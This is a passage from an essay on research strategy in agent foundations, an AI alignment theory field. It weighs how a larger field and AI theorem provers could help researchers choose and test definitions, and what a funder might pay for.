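A larger field would probably speed this up. With the odds assumed in the earlier example about theorists, the chance that anyone develops a given result is about 17 per cent in a field of ten and 50 per cent in a field of 35. But more people would help only if some were willing to work on other people's frameworks.

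### Can AI provers help to choose definitions?

AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, but proofs may not be what agent foundations lacks. The mathematician David Bessis describes a similar case in *The fall of the theorem economy*. As soon as he thought of one of his theorems, he knew it was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and inventing the concepts that made it easy to state. He adds that research is not always like this.

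AI can help with definitions too, at least once somebody has the idea. Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that they gave an AI system informal descriptions of their ideas, and it turned them into precise definitions and statements. The result contained mistakes but was a very good first draft. However, Kearns and Roth already knew the outline of their proofs, and they worked in a subject with standard mathematical terms, which agent foundations often lacks.

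Provers should be most useful for discarding bad definitions. Suppose a theorist has twenty candidate definitions and needs two weeks to check whether each has sensible consequences, or forty weeks in total. If a prover cuts that to one day per candidate, the theorist finishes in four working weeks and has time to try stranger ideas. Logical induction would have suited this method well, because researchers already had a list of properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. A prover could have tested any proposed rule against that list.

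But the list came from decades of argument among logicians and philosophers, and a prover would have worked just as well from a bad list. So as provers improve, people who can say what a definition of agency should achieve become more valuable.

A funder could roughly double the number of full-time researchers in agent foundations by paying ten more salaries. Some of the money could pay a few logicians, philosophers and experimenters from outside the field to spend a year trying to break its definitions or derive predictions from them. If they made rapid progress, isolation or a lack of experiments would probably have been the main obstacle. If they could not agree on what would count as breaking a definition, hiring more theorists to work on the same questions would be hard to justify.
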